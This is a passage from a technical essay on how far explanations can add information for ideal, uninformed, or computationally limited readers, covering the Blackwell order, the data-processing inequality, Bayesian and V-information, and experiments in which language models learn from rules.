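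Two signals can even carry the same number of bits and be equally accurate but differ in value. *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order* (Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues, 2017) gives an abstract example, and *Shannon's comparison of channels characterized by optimal decision making* (Lämmel and Shikhman, 2019) restates it with the payoffs. In medical terms, one test detects 90 per cent of people with a condition and never gives a false alarm. The other detects everyone with the condition but gives a false alarm for 10 per cent of healthy people. If half the patients have the condition, each test carries about 0.758 bits and is right 95 per cent of the time. But suppose a correct diagnosis is worth 2 for a sick patient and 1 for a healthy one. The second test then has the higher expected payoff, 1.45 against 1.40, because it misdiagnoses only healthy patients, for whom a correct diagnosis is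 worth less.

These comparisons all assume that half the patients are ill. Rauh and colleagues call a signal "more capable" if it carries more bits at every base rate, and note that Körner and Marton had already shown in 1975 that such a signal need not be better for every decision. The half-blank signal is an example. As long as "high" or "low" stays right for 80 per cent of ill patients and 80 per cent of healthy ones, the half-blank signal carries more bits than the word does at every base rate strictly between 0 and 1, but it still gives lower accuracy when half the patients are ill.

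Rauh and colleagues' own example is stranger, because removing detail improves the decision. To put it in medical terms again, suppose that three-eighths of patients are healthy, three-eighths have disease A and a quarter have disease B. Treatment A pays 1 for a patient with disease A, treatment B pays 1 for a patient with disease B, and any other combination pays 0. Without a test, the best policy is to give everyone treatment A, which pays 3/8 on average. There are two tests:

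- The detailed test is negative for all healthy patients, and positive for two-thirds of patients with A and everyone with B.
- The blurred test is positive for everyone with B and for a third of all other patients, whether they are healthy or have A.

The detailed test carries about 0.656 bits about the patient's state, more than twice the blurred test's 0.311, but it does not raise the payoff in this decision. Treatment A is the better choice after a negative result, and it is still as good as treatment B after a positive one, because diseases A and B are then equally likely. The blurred test raises the payoff from 3/8 to 1/2, because a negative result rules out disease B and a positive one makes B the most likely disease. Much of the detailed test's extra information is about who is healthy, and neither treatment has any payoff for healthy patients.

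A laboratory would get the blurred test by replacing each sample from a patient without B with one from a randomly chosen patient without B, then running the detailed test. This is coarse-graining, since it discards the difference between being healthy and having A. Blackwell's theorem is about distorting a test's result, but this procedure distorts the test's input, so it does not contradict the theorem.

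Rauh and colleagues overstate their result when they say that coarse-graining of this kind lowers the information for every mix of patients. Their proof works only if the ratio of healthy patients to patients with A stays fixed. If half the patients have A, half have B and none are healthy, the blurred test carries about 0.459 bits and the detailed test about 0.191. The example still shows that the test with more bits can be worth less, but the half-blank signal is a safer illustration of a signal that has more bits at every base rate.

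### Scoring explanations in bits

If I(Y;E|X) = 0, an ideal reader who has X gains nothing from E in any decision. Conversely, if E adds no value in any decision, it adds none in the card-guessing game, so I(Y;E|X) must be zero. Every explanation computed from the input scores zero for this reader, so bits can only rank explanations for readers who don't see the input.

For those readers, bits are a reliable guide when one explanation is a garbling of the other. If a program cuts a list of ten highlighted words to three, the short list cannot carry more bits or be more useful to an ideal reader in any decision. If neither explanation is a garbling of the other, the one with more bits is sure to be better in at least one decision, such as the card-guessing game, but it may be worse in the decision the reader faces. A study that ranks explanation methods by I(E;Y) could therefore put them in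 the wrong order for a surgeon. To check, the researchers would have to specify the surgeon's payoffs.

Bits make more sense when there is no particular decision to make. Lindley's *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment* (1956) proposed using Shannon's measure to design experiments meant to gain knowledge about the world rather than to reach decisions, and contrasted this approach with Blackwell's methods. An explanation written for readers with many unknown purposes may be closer to Lindley's case than to the surgeon's.

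When the label has two values, we can also compare signals for all decisions at once. Guo and colleagues cite a result by Hu and Wu that comparing the signals at every threshold for acting is enough. "High" or "low" is worth more than the half-blank signal for thresholds between 0.4 and 0.6, and less outside that range, so neither is better for everyone. When the payoffs are uncertain, Guo and colleagues suggest using a signal's value at its worst threshold. Over all thresholds, that value is zero even for the full score, because no score justifies an operation if the threshold is above 0.95. The method therefore seems useful only when restricted to thresholds that readers might plausibly have.

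With three or more labels, comparing the explanations on every choice between two actions is no longer enough. *The Blackwell relation defines no lattice* (Bertschinger and Rauh, 2013) gives a three-label example. We can instead look for a table q(w|v) that turns one explanation into the other. If the explanations have finitely many values and we know how they relate to the label, this search is a linear program, which a computer can usually solve quickly.

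## Explanations that carry information from outside the input

An explanation gives an ideal reader no new information about the label Y if three premises hold: the explainer, whether a person or a program, used no information about Y beyond what is in the input X; the reader has all of X; and the reader knows how Y depends on X. Real explanations often break at least one of these premises, and how much they can then add depends on which one.

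A single bound covers every case. Let K stand for what the reader already has, and S for whatever else the explainer used. If the explainer made E from K and S, with any randomness independent of Y given both, then E adds nothing for someone who has K and S together. The chain rule gives

I(Y;(S,E)|K) = I(Y;S|K) + I(Y;E|K,S) = I(Y;S|K).

E alone cannot add more than S and E together, so

I(Y;E|K) ≤ I(Y;S|K).

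This is the data-processing inequality applied to a longer chain, in which the explanation depends on the label through K and S instead of through X alone. The explanation can give the reader at most the information that the explainer had and the reader lacked. The upper bounds for the test score are as follows.

| What the explainer has that the reader lacks | Most that the explanation can add, in bits |
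|---|---|
| The label itself | 0.610 |
| A scan that is right 80 per cent of the time | 0.155 |
| The full score, if the reader has only "high" or "low" | 0.112 |
| Whether high scores point to the condition or away from it | 0.390 |

### The explainer knew the label

If S is the label, the ceiling is H(Y|X), all the uncertainty about the label that remains once the input is known. An explanation reaches this ceiling by revealing the label. If a nurse writes a certain note after every positive biopsy and never otherwise, the note adds an average of 0.610 bits for a reader who has the score. The gain is 0.934 bits for patients who score 1 or 2, but only 0.286 bits for those who score 0 or 3, because the score already nearly determines their biopsy results.

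A leak can also be small. Suppose an annotator who knows the labels uses the word "worrying" in 60 per cent of notes about ill patients and 40 per cent of notes about healthy ones, regardless of the score. The word then adds about 0.016 bits, as much as the opinion of the colleague who is right 60 per cent of the time.

Explanations collected from people can easily carry information from outside the input. Hase and Bansal (2021), in *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?*, describe such data as people's answers when asked why a data point has a particular label, a question that reveals the label to them. They note that free-form answers tend to state the label outright in tasks such as question answering. A model that receives these answers as input becomes more accurate, but a person has already done the labelling, and that work "could be mistaken as an improvement in model performance".

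The gain disappears when the model has to predict a new case, because nobody yet knows the label that the explanation is supposed to justify. A program can guess the label and explain its guess, but the guess comes from X, so the explanation again adds nothing for an ideal reader. Hase and Bansal describe an earlier system whose model saw each example's own explanation during training, although new examples would have none. A model trained this way may learn to depend on a clue that new examples lack, so experimenters need to test for leaked labels.

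### The explainer saw other evidence

An explainer might instead have evidence S that is informative about the label but doesn't fully determine it, such as a scan, an earlier medical record or a document found by a search. The explanation can then add at most I(Y;S|X) to the information the input gives about the label. Suppose the scan is right 80 per cent of the time, with mistakes unrelated to the score. It adds about 0.155 bits to the information the score gives about the label and lowers the Bayes error from 20 to 12.5 per cent. An explanation that reports the scan's result accurately conveys all of this added information. If the explanation misreports the result at random one time in ten, it adds only about 0.096 bits.

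People can also have evidence from outside the input. A doctor who has examined a patient may know things that aren't in any database, in which case the payoff R(X) calculated from the recorded input is no longer an upper limit on what the doctor can achieve. Guo and colleagues propose testing for such evidence by recording the decisions people make without an explanation, then calculating how well an ideal reader could do with the model's input alone and with the input and those decisions together. If the decisions raise the payoff, people must have had evidence that the model lacked.

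The same test could check whether an explanation contains outside evidence, but it can miss weak evidence. The colleague's opinion carries 0.016 bits beyond the score, yet it never changes the best guess. Even if the colleague thinks a patient with a score of 2 is healthy, the chance of illness falls only from 65 to about 55 per cent. A test that uses accuracy as the payoff would show no gain, so it makes sense to repeat the test with several payoffs.

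### The reader sees only part of the input

An explanation computed entirely from X can still be informative for someone who does not have all of X. If the reader has only T, some reduced version of the input, the ceiling is

I(Y;X|T) = I(X;Y) − I(T;Y),

which is the information about Y lost in the reduction. For a reader who knows only "high" or "low", the ceiling is 0.112 bits, and an explanation reaches it by adding whether the score is extreme. This does not change the error rate, but it is worth 0.125 per patient to the surgeon for whom a needless operation costs 9.

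Many people who use a model see only its prediction. If the model predicts the condition whenever the score is high, its prediction reveals only whether the score is high, and an explanation can add at most 0.112 bits. The poor model predicts the condition whenever the score is extreme. Its prediction alone carries no information about the condition, so an explanation can add up to the full 0.390 bits.

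Guo and colleagues also describe a "misinformed" reader, who receives the input through noise. Suppose a reader hears "high" or "low", and the word is wrong one time in ten. This reader has 0.173 bits about the condition, and an explanation based on the true score can add as much as 0.217 bits more. Someone who skims a long record is in a similar position, because their input is only what they have taken in.

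Explanations that carry outside information can also cause problems in experiments. No two X-rays are identical, so in a calculation that treats each image as its own category, every image predicts its label perfectly. To avoid this, Guo and colleagues group similar inputs into clusters and estimate the ideal payoff from the clusters. But if the program still computes its explanations from the original images, the explanations may contain details that the clusters omit. People in the experiment could then beat the supposed upper limit without contradicting any theorem. Guo and colleagues therefore recommend using the same coarsened signals in the user study and the calculation.

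### The reader does not know how the label depends on the input

The ideal reader has so far known the joint distribution of all the variables. A reader who does not know it can treat the law that connects Y to X as one more unknown, Θ, and give each possible law a probability. Suppose the explainer knows Θ and uses it to write E. Given X, the explanation is related to the label only through the law, so E → Θ → Y is a Markov chain, and

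I(Y;E|X) ≤ I(Y;Θ|X) = H(Y|X) − H(Y|X,Θ).

The entropies now average over all the laws that the reader considers possible.

Suppose a reader sees a bit A, which is 0 or 1 equally often, and knows that Y is either equal to A or its opposite, but has no idea which. Both values of Y are equally likely whatever A is, so the reader has 1 bit of uncertainty about Y, and the statement "Y equals A" removes all of it.

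The same statement applies to every case. For someone who already knows the law, it is a constant, with zero entropy and therefore no mutual information with anything. A reader who cannot see A learns nothing about Y from it, because Y is still equally likely to be 0 or 1. Only a reader who has the input but does not know the law gains a full bit from the statement.

If nobody reveals the true labels, this reader would lose 1 bit on each of a hundred cases without the statement and nothing with it. But a single labelled case makes the statement redundant, because the reader can work out the law from seeing A and Y together once.

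When the law doesn't fully determine the label, replacing the explanation takes more examples. Suppose a reader sees the full test score but thinks high scores are equally likely to point to the condition or away from it, so the chances in the original table might apply in reverse order. Every score then leaves both labels equally likely. Learning the direction lowers the uncertainty from 1 bit to 0.610, a gain of 0.390 bits. If the reader has already seen one patient's score and diagnosis, learning the direction provides about 0.22 bits on average, and after two patients it provides about 0.14.

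Xu and Raginsky (2020), in *Minimum Excess Risk in Bayesian Learning*, study this shrinking gap in general. They divide the lowest loss a learner can achieve into the loss that would remain if the law were known and an excess due to not knowing it. For the card-game penalty, the excess equals I(Y;Θ|X,D), where D is the labelled data the learner has seen. In the example with the unknown direction, the reader's 1 bit divides into 0.610 bits that would remain if the law were known and an excess of 0.390 bits. No general statement about the law can remove the 0.610 bits.

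For many other losses, the same mutual information gives an upper bound on the excess. With n examples and d unknown parameters in the law, the bound eventually shrinks in proportion to d/n or its square root, depending on the loss.

The ceiling is an average over the reader's uncertainty, so a single explanation can exceed it. Suppose the reader of A gives the law "Y equals A" a 10 per cent probability, which puts the ceiling at about 0.47 bits. If that law is true, learning it reduces the reader's surprise at the next label by about 3.3 bits, because the reader would otherwise have given the right label a probability of only 10 per cent. If that law is false, learning the true one reduces the surprise by only about 0.15 bits.

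The reader must also know how the explanation relates to the law. Guo and colleagues describe an "uninformed" reader who knows nothing about how the input or the prediction relates to the label. This reader cannot judge whether a list of important features supports the prediction, and needs something more direct, such as the probability that the prediction is correct.

In Hase and Bansal's synthetic task, explanations helped because the model could learn from them which task to perform. Their system retrieved explanations of earlier examples and gave them to the 2019 language model RoBERTa as extra input. RoBERTa reached more than 95 per cent accuracy, compared with less than 65 per cent without explanations. Because the explanations came from other examples, they could help without leaking the new example's label.

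The method did not improve results on three existing datasets with human-written explanations. Hase and Bansal suggest that at least one of six conditions for success did not hold there. They also raise the possibility that, for some tasks, people cannot provide any information beyond what a model has already learned or can infer from the input. In that case, I(Y;Θ|X,D) is already close to zero.

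### Bayesian mutual information

Standard information theory gives data no value because it defines entropy using the true distribution. If we know that a coin is fair, a record of a thousand earlier tosses does not reduce our uncertainty about the next one. The record is informative when we do not know the coin's bias. Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, give a measure of information for a particular reader who does not know the true distribution.

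Their reader starts with a probability for each possible law, updates these probabilities on data D, and averages over the laws to get a prediction q(y|x,D). The measure scores this prediction by how often each outcome really occurs:

H_B(Y|X,D) = −Σ p(x,y) log₂ q(y|x,D).

Here p is the true distribution and q is the reader's belief. This is the reader's actual average penalty in the card-guessing game, and it is never below the true conditional entropy. The Bayesian mutual information is the fall in this penalty when the reader gains access to X:

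I_B(X→Y|D) = H_B(Y|D) − H_B(Y|X,D).

We can measure the value of an explanation in the same way, as H_B(Y|X,D) − H_B(Y|X,E,D). For the reader who is unsure whether Y equals A, a true statement of the law is still worth 1 bit.

Unlike ordinary mutual information, the measure can be negative, so it can represent explanations that mislead. In one of Pimentel and Cotterell's examples, two binary variables are unrelated, but the reader believes they match with probability two-thirds. The reader expects seeing one variable to provide about 0.08 bits about the other, but it actually raises the average penalty from 1 bit to about 1.085, so the Bayesian mutual information is about −0.085 bits. A false explanation does more harm the more the reader trusts it. If the reader of A becomes 90 per cent sure of the wrong law, the penalty rises from 1 bit to about 3.3.

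Pimentel and Cotterell prove that the data-processing inequality fails for this measure. In their counterexample, X is a count, and the chance that Y = 1 depends on how far X is above its mean. The reader knows everything except the mean, so a count of 12 is hard to interpret. The chance is about 98 per cent if the mean is 8, but about 5 per cent if it is 15. If someone subtracts the true mean first, the reader can calculate the chance exactly, so processing has made the input more useful.

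But whoever subtracted the mean had to know it. The processed count is a function of both X and Θ, so it brings in information the reader lacked. The ordinary inequality holds on the chain that includes Θ, and the gain, averaged over the means the reader considers possible, is at most I(Y;Θ|X).

Their experiments tested this by training small neural networks to identify parts of speech, or grammatical relations between words, from the numerical codes that larger language models produce for each word. The networks received anything from one labelled example to a full dataset in English, Basque, Marathi or Turkish. With very few English examples, networks using codes from BERT and related models overfitted and predicted grammatical relations less well than if they had ignored the codes. With more data, the codes became informative. A language model computes these codes from the sentence, but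 its parameters also reflect a large amount of other text, so the codes can provide information about the language that the few labelled examples do not.

Pimentel and Cotterell show that the Bayesian mutual information approaches Shannon's I(X;Y) as the data grow, if the reader's initial beliefs allow for the true distribution and some technical conditions hold. They also show that it never exceeds I(X;Y) if the reader's belief about how common each label is overall is at least as accurate as the average of the reader's beliefs given X.

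### Giving a language model the true formula

Li (2026), in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, reports an experiment in which an explanation clearly helps a language model. Li generated 10,000 artificial credit scores with the formula

Score = 850 + 2.5 × history − 15 × inquiries − 4 × delinquencies − 100 × utilization,

where the four features varied independently. GPT-4o then predicted scores from the features, with or without an explanation of how the features determine the score. To make imperfect explanations, Li randomly changed the weights of the features.

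| Explanation given to GPT-4o | Root-mean-square error, in points |
|---|---|
| None | 5.97 |
| Formula with 10% noise | 3.36 |
| Formula with 5% noise | 1.84 |
| Formula with 1% noise | 0.98 |
| True formula | 0.81 |

The features determine the score exactly, so a reader who knew the formula and could calculate without mistakes would make no errors and learn nothing from the explanation. GPT-4o did not know the formula, so the explanation improved its predictions by giving it information about the formula. The explanation was the same for every customer, like "Y equals A". The noisy versions are garblings of the true formula, so it makes sense that they helped less.

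Not all of the improvement has to come from new information. Predicting the average score for everyone would give an error of about 69 points. GPT-4o's error was 5.97, so it must already have had much information about the formula, most likely from labelled examples in its prompt. Anyone who knows that the formula is linear can solve for its five numbers from five suitable examples. If the prompt contained that many, the explanation mainly supplied the result of a calculation that GPT-4o had failed to do. The remaining error of 0.81 also suggests mistakes in calculation or rounding, since the true formula leaves nothing uncertain. The result therefore reflects limits on computation as well as missing information about the formula.

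### What Li's theorems prove

Li argues that explaining and predicting support each other, and offers four theorems. None of them contradicts the data-processing inequality, because they concern explanations that describe the law, and they depend on strong assumptions.

Theorem 1 considers an explanation that predicts about as well as the true model overall but does worse in some region of cases. If cases from that region become more common, the explanation's disadvantage grows. Li concludes that no single simplifying explanation is reliable under every distribution. This follows if such a region exists, but the exact credit-score formula has none.

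Theorem 2 is the most relevant to accuracy. An explanation leads the reader to assume some distribution Q, while the data really follow P. If losses lie between 0 and B, the model that is best under Q has an excess loss under P of at most

2B √(½ KL(P‖Q)),

where KL(P‖Q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average extra penalty, measured with natural logarithms, for predicting with Q instead of P. Li assumes that the divergence is small whenever the explanation is close to the truth. The bound then shows that a nearly true explanation cannot do much harm, but it does not show that the explanation beats having none, because it compares the explained model only with the best possible model. It can also be loose. With B = 1 and a divergence of 0.02, it allows an excess loss of 0.2, or 20 extra mistakes per 100 predictions.

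In Theorem 3, Li states that some explanations are both close to the truth and good for prediction. Li calls the set of them the "Rashomon Explanation", after the established term for the many models that can fit the same data almost equally well. Li assumes in the proof that a very unfaithful explanation cannot lead to accurate predictions. That assumption can easily fail. For example, if two features always agree, a rule that credits the wrong one predicts just as well as the true rule.

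According to Theorem 4, Li's method converges and can find every explanation in the set. Convergence follows from the assumption that each round of revision brings any two explanations closer together. Li supports this assumption with a run in which the changes shrank by a factor of about 0.4 per round, which is encouraging but much weaker than the assumption itself. The claim that the method can find every explanation is nearly the same as another assumption, that some starting point leads arbitrarily close to each one.

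### Rules learned from labelled examples

For real data, where nobody knows the true formula, Li built a system that uses a language model in three roles. One agent reads labelled training examples and writes rules for predicting the label. Another uses the rules to predict new cases. A third reviews the mistakes alongside the true labels and requests better rules. The system repeats this from many starting prompts and keeps the claims that most of the explanations share.

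Li tested it on predicting which bank customers would leave and how long transplant patients would survive without a relapse or other serious event. The survival error is again the root-mean-square error.

| Method | Accuracy for bank customers | Error for survival, in months |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 92.1% | 19.8 |
| Prediction without explanations | 90.3% | 21.3 |
| Explanations without learning from mistakes | 83.8% | 26.4 |
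| One pass, without repetition | 73.6% | 38.4 |
| Winning entry in the public competition | 90.2% | 20.4 |

The full system beat prediction without explanations by 1.8 percentage points and about 1.5 months. But the two weaker versions also wrote explanations, and both did much worse than prediction without them. The instruction to predict strictly from the rules may have made bad rules especially harmful. These results suggest that the full system improved because it repeatedly corrected its rules with labelled examples, which put more accurate information about the law into the rules. They do not show that models generally predict better when they explain themselves.

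Leaked labels could produce similar gains, and Li took some precautions. Both datasets appeared after GPT-4o's training cutoff, so the model is unlikely to have memorised the answers. The competition organisers also withheld the labels of their test cases, and on these the full system still ranked customers and patients slightly better than the winning entries did. This is good evidence for the system as a whole but weaker evidence for the explanations, because Li compared versions with and without them only on a separate split of the labelled data. Li also used part of that split to decide when to stop revising the rules, and does not make clear whether those cases counted towards the reported accuracy.

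A larger experiment used data from the Chinese video platform Kuaishou to predict whether users would click on a live stream. Li balanced the data so that half of the cases were clicks.

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One attempt, prediction only | 65.0% |
| One attempt, with learning from mistakes | 68.9% |
| Repeated training, with an uninformative explanation | 71.1% |
| Repeated training, with a fixed prompt for explanations | 75.1% |
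| Full system | 77.1% |
| Best specialised click-prediction model | 76.1% |

The 12-point gap between the first version and the full system should not be credited entirely to the explanations, since the full system also trained repeatedly on labelled data. A fairer comparison is with the uninformative explanation, which was about as long as a real one but unrelated to the case. The full system did 6 points better. The content of the explanations therefore seems to matter, although irrelevant text can also distract a model that has been told to follow it, which would exaggerate the difference.

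The system's first rules predicted clicks partly from the price of the user's device, and were 66.8 per cent accurate on 1,000 validation cases. After being given its mistakes, the system revised the rules to drop the price requirement and rely more on how often users had clicked before, which raised accuracy to 74.7 per cent. Two more revisions raised it to 77.1 per cent. Adding users' and streamers' past behaviour to the fixed facts about them had a comparable effect, raising the full system's accuracy from 70.3 to 77.1 per cent and that of a standard model that writes no explanations from 69.4 to 75.2 per cent.

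The system also writes a reason for each prediction, such as that a user's past click rate is very low. It derives these reasons from the general rules and the user's record, so they add nothing for an ideal reader who has both. The rules themselves can help a reader who has only the record, because they summarise the labelled training data D. If the language model brings no other knowledge of the law, the rules are related to a new user's label only through those data, which gives

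I(Y;E|X) ≤ I(Y;D|X) ≤ I(Y;Θ|X).

An ideal reader who already had the training data would learn nothing from the rules. Once the chain includes everything the explainer used, the data-processing inequality holds here too, as it does for leaked labels, outside evidence and partly hidden inputs.

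## Theory for readers with limited computing power or data

In Li's credit-score experiment, GPT-4o still made small errors after it was given the true formula, probably because it miscalculated or rounded. A reader can have all the relevant information and still predict badly. An explanation may then help by reducing the work the reader has to do, even though it would give an ideal reader no new information. To measure that help, we first have to specify what the reader can do.

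### V-information

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, by Yilun Xu and colleagues, describes a reader by the set V of prediction rules the reader can use, called a "predictive family". V might contain all linear rules, or all neural networks of a certain size. Each rule f turns an input x into a forecast f[x], which gives every possible label a probability. Each rule also has a forecast f[∅] for when there is no input.

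V must meet one condition, "optional ignorance", which means that the reader can always ignore the input. If any rule in V ever produces a forecast P, then V must also contain a rule that always produces P, with any input or none. Most machine-learning models satisfy the condition, because setting some weights to zero makes them ignore the input.

The V-entropy is the lowest average penalty in the card-guessing game for a player who can use only the rules in V:

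H_V(Y|X) = inf E[−log₂ f[X](Y)], over all f in V,

where "inf" means the lowest value that the rules reach or come arbitrarily close to. H_V(Y) is the same quantity with f[∅] in place of f[X]. The V-information is the difference:

I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X).

If V contains every possible rule, V-information equals Shannon's mutual information. Other choices of V give other familiar statistics. Suppose Y is a number, and each rule forecasts it with a bell curve of variance ½ centred on a linear function of the input. With natural logarithms, the V-information is then the variance of Y multiplied by R², the share of the variance that linear regression explains. If the input and Y are uncorrelated, the input has no usable information for this linear reader, even if the mutual information is positive.

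Like mutual information, V-information is never negative, and it is zero when X and Y are independent. Adding rules to V never raises either of the two V-entropies, but their difference, the V-information, can rise or fall.

Like mutual information, V-information cannot represent a misleading explanation, because it assumes the reader has found the best rule in V. V-information also has a pointwise version for single cases, which *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes can be negative.

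Measuring V-information in bits can also mislead, because the value can exceed the entropy of the target. A reader who can only state a probability of 10 or 90 per cent has an average log loss of about 1.74 bits when predicting a fair coin toss with no evidence, and about 0.15 bits after seeing the result. The result therefore carries 1.58 bits of V-information about a coin whose entropy is 1 bit. This cannot happen if V contains the forecast that matches the overall frequency of each label, because H_V(Y) then equals H(Y) and the V-information is at most I(X;Y).

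### The exclusive-or example

V-information does not obey the data-processing inequality. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that Yilun Xu and colleagues never explicitly prove this, but a small example is enough to show it.

Let the input X be two independent fair bits, A and B. The label Y is their exclusive-or, which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they are the same. An ideal reader can work out Y from the input, so I(X;Y) = 1 bit.

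Now suppose V contains only logistic rules on the separate bits. A rule of this kind computes

z = aA + bB + c

and gives Y = 1 the probability 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). A positive z favours 1 and a negative z favours 0. Whatever the weights are,

z(0,0) + z(1,1) = z(0,1) + z(1,0),

since both sides equal a + b + 2c. The reader would like the left side to be low, because the label there is 0, and the right side to be high, because the label there is 1. The equation rules this out. Moving z in the right direction for one pair of inputs moves it equally far in the wrong direction for the other, and the penalty for being wrong grows faster than the penalty for being right shrinks. The best the reader can do is to set z to 0 everywhere and always forecast 50 per cent. That costs 1 bit, the same as having no input, so I_V(X→Y) = 0.

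Suppose an explanation E gives the exclusive-or. We can keep the same set of rules by replacing A with E and B with zero. With a = 20 and c = −10, the rule gives the correct label a probability above 99.99 per cent. Larger weights bring the penalty as close to zero as we like, so the usable information is now 1 bit.

| | Shannon information about Y | Usable information for the logistic reader |
|---|---|---|
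| The input (A and B) | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| The explanation (their exclusive-or) | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| What the explanation adds to the input | 0 bits | 1 bit |

For the last row, we assume that the logistic reader keeps A and B and receives E as a third input. The value in that row is a conditional form of V-information, the kind of quantity that *Conditional probing* (2021) uses to measure usable information beyond a baseline.

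A related problem with more bits is hard even for much stronger readers. Suppose the label is the exclusive-or of an unknown subset of many bits. Finzi and colleagues cite a 2018 proof by Ran Raz that a learner needs exponentially many random examples to find the subset unless its memory grows at least as fast as the square of the number of bits. An explanation that identified the subset could replace all of those examples.

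### Why the inequality fails

The inequality holds for an ideal reader because anyone who has X can compute E and then apply the best rule for E. A limited reader can do this only if the two steps combined are still a rule in V. A logistic rule applied to the exclusive-or of A and B is not a logistic rule on A and B, so the argument fails for a reader limited to logistic rules.

van Rooyen (2026), in *Beyond Blackwell*, shows that this requirement is all the inequality needs. It holds for a restricted set of rules whenever processing a signal first and then applying an allowed rule counts as an allowed rule for the original signal. Some restrictions meet the requirement automatically. For example, a law might require a lender's decisions to have the same error rates for two groups of customers. This restricts how the decisions relate to the facts, not how the lender calculates them, so processing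 the data still cannot help the lender. Van Rooyen leaves limits on computing to later work.

*Conformal Prediction Sets Quantify Information Gain* (2026) proves that the inequality still holds with any loss function that has finitely many actions as the penalty, as long as the reader may use any rule.

By the same requirement, some explanations cannot help. A program that always swaps A and B, or always deletes B, gives the logistic reader no additional usable information, because the reader could get the same effect by changing the weights. But a program that chooses what to delete based on the input can help. Suppose it sets both bits to 0 when they agree and leaves them alone when they differ. The inputs (0,0) and (1,1) then look the same, and a logistic rule can separate them from the other two. This raises the usable information from 0 bits to 1, even though the program only removes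 information. Tools that highlight different words in each review may help in a similar way, because choosing the words is itself a computation.

However limited the reader is, no explanation computed from X can bring the average penalty below H(Y|X). The most it can add is therefore

H_V(Y|X) − H(Y|X).

An explanation can give a limited reader up to 1 bit for the exclusive-or, but only about 0.007 bits for the medical test from the earlier sections. For that test, the best logistic rule on the score leaves about 0.617 bits of uncertainty about the condition, compared with 0.610 for an ideal reader.

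### The encryption example

Yilun Xu and colleagues illustrate the idea with RSA encryption, in which anyone can encode a message with a public key but decoding it requires a private key. A reader with unlimited computing power could work out the private key from the public one, so the message and its encrypted form have the same mutual information with any label, such as the message's topic. But if V is a set of ordinary language-processing functions, the encrypted text has almost no usable information about the topic, while the decrypted text may have a lot.

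In Pimentel and Cotterell's example of a count with an unknown mean, the processing brought in knowledge of the mean. Decryption adds no such outside knowledge, because the public key determines the private key, and an ideal reader could therefore work out the decrypted text from the ciphertext and the public key.

Encryption also shows that V-information, unlike mutual information, depends on direction. Cryptographers rely on one-way functions, which are easy to compute but, as far as anyone knows, infeasible to reverse. If h is such a function and V contains every rule a fast program can compute, then X has far more usable information about h(X) than h(X) has about X.

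### Learning from few examples

V-information assumes that the reader has found the best rule in V. A reader who must learn a rule from a few labelled examples will usually find a worse one. Turgeman and Tirer study how processing can help such a reader.

The setup has two equally common classes. Each example is a point in d dimensions, and the points in each class form a Gaussian cloud with the same spread σ in every direction. One cloud is centred at μ and the other at −μ. The separation S = ‖μ‖²/σ² measures how far apart the clouds are relative to their spread.

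The classifier averages the N training examples from each class and assigns a new point to the class with the nearer average. The ideal classifier uses the true class centres instead, which the averages approach as N grows. The ideal classifier's error is Q(√S), where Q(t) is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds t. For S = 4, this error is about 2.3 per cent.

The processing keeps k of the d dimensions, chosen so that the distance between the centres does not shrink. It therefore discards only directions in which the two classes look the same. This loses no information about the class, so the ideal classifier's error stays at 2.3 per cent.

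When both classes have N training examples, the classifier's error is approximately

Q( √S / √(1 + (d/(2S) + 1)/N + d/(4SN²)) ).

After the reduction, the same formula applies with k in place of d. For S = 4 it gives the following errors.

| Training examples per class | Error in 1,000 dimensions | Error after reduction to 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44% | 33% |
| 10 | 30% | 10% |
| 100 | 9.2% | 3.0% |
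| 1,000 | 3.0% | 2.3% |
| Unlimited | 2.3% | 2.3% |

With the reduction, the classifier reaches 10 per cent error from 10 examples per class. Without it, the classifier would need about 90, because each estimated average has a random error in every dimension. With 10 examples in 1,000 dimensions, the squared length of that error is about 100σ², while the squared length of the true centre is 4σ², so the classifier mostly compares new points with noise. Removing 900 irrelevant dimensions removes 90 per cent of the squared error. An explanation that lists the relevant features could help a learner in a similar way.

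Turgeman and Tirer prove that the approximate error falls for every finite N, every positive separation and every k below d. The approximation improves as the number of dimensions grows, so the proof is less informative about reductions to a handful of dimensions. They prove a similar result for unequal numbers of training examples, under some conditions on the separation and the sample size. They also prove that the largest relative gain, over all values of N, is greater when the classes are further apart, which is surprising because reduction might seem less useful for well-separated classes.

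For explanations, the source of the reduction matters. Keeping 100 directions at random would preserve only about a tenth of the separation, and the formula gives an error of about 43 per cent, worse than with no reduction. Turgeman and Tirer show that a good reduction can be learned from enough unlabelled examples, because they contain information about the direction of μ that the classifier lacks.

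The classifier uses its 20 labelled examples almost perfectly. Someone who knew everything about the setup except the direction of μ, and who used those examples perfectly, would still be wrong about 29 per cent of the time. Almost all of the improvement from 30 to 10 per cent therefore comes from new information about how the label depends on the input, as with the formula that Li gave GPT-4o. An ideal reader who also had the unlabelled examples would gain nothing from the reduction.

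### Tests with noisy images

Turgeman and Tirer also tested processing on images. They added random noise to CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and trained a standard image classifier, ResNet18, either on the noisy images or on versions that another network had cleaned. Cleaning lowered the error. As the number of training examples grew, the relative gain rose and then fell, as it does in the table above. The peak gain was larger at the lower of the two noise levels, which also agrees with the theory.

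The cleaning network had been trained on 15,000 clean photographs that the classifier was not trained on, so it added outside knowledge of what photographs look like. But the results were similar when Turgeman and Tirer trained the network without any clean photographs.

Another test used Mini-ImageNet, which has 100 classes. One network learned, without labels, to encode each noisy image as 256 numbers. A small classifier given these numbers made fewer errors than a larger one, ResNet50, given the noisy images. Both the classifier and the input differed, so the encoding may not explain all of the improvement. Encoding also helped on CIFAR-10, more than cleaning the images did.

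These experiments agree with the theory about when processing helps most, but they do not separate the benefit of easier learning from the benefit of additional unlabelled images. Separating the two would require the comparison classifier to learn from those images as well.

### Epiplexity

Finzi and colleagues ask what a reader with limited computing time can learn from a whole dataset D. They consider all programs that can calculate the probability of a dataset, and generate similar data, within T steps. From these they take the program P* that minimises

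|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(D)].

The first term is the length of the program in bits. The second is the average number of bits needed to record the data with the program's help. Finzi and colleagues define

- the epiplexity S_T(D) as the length of P*, and
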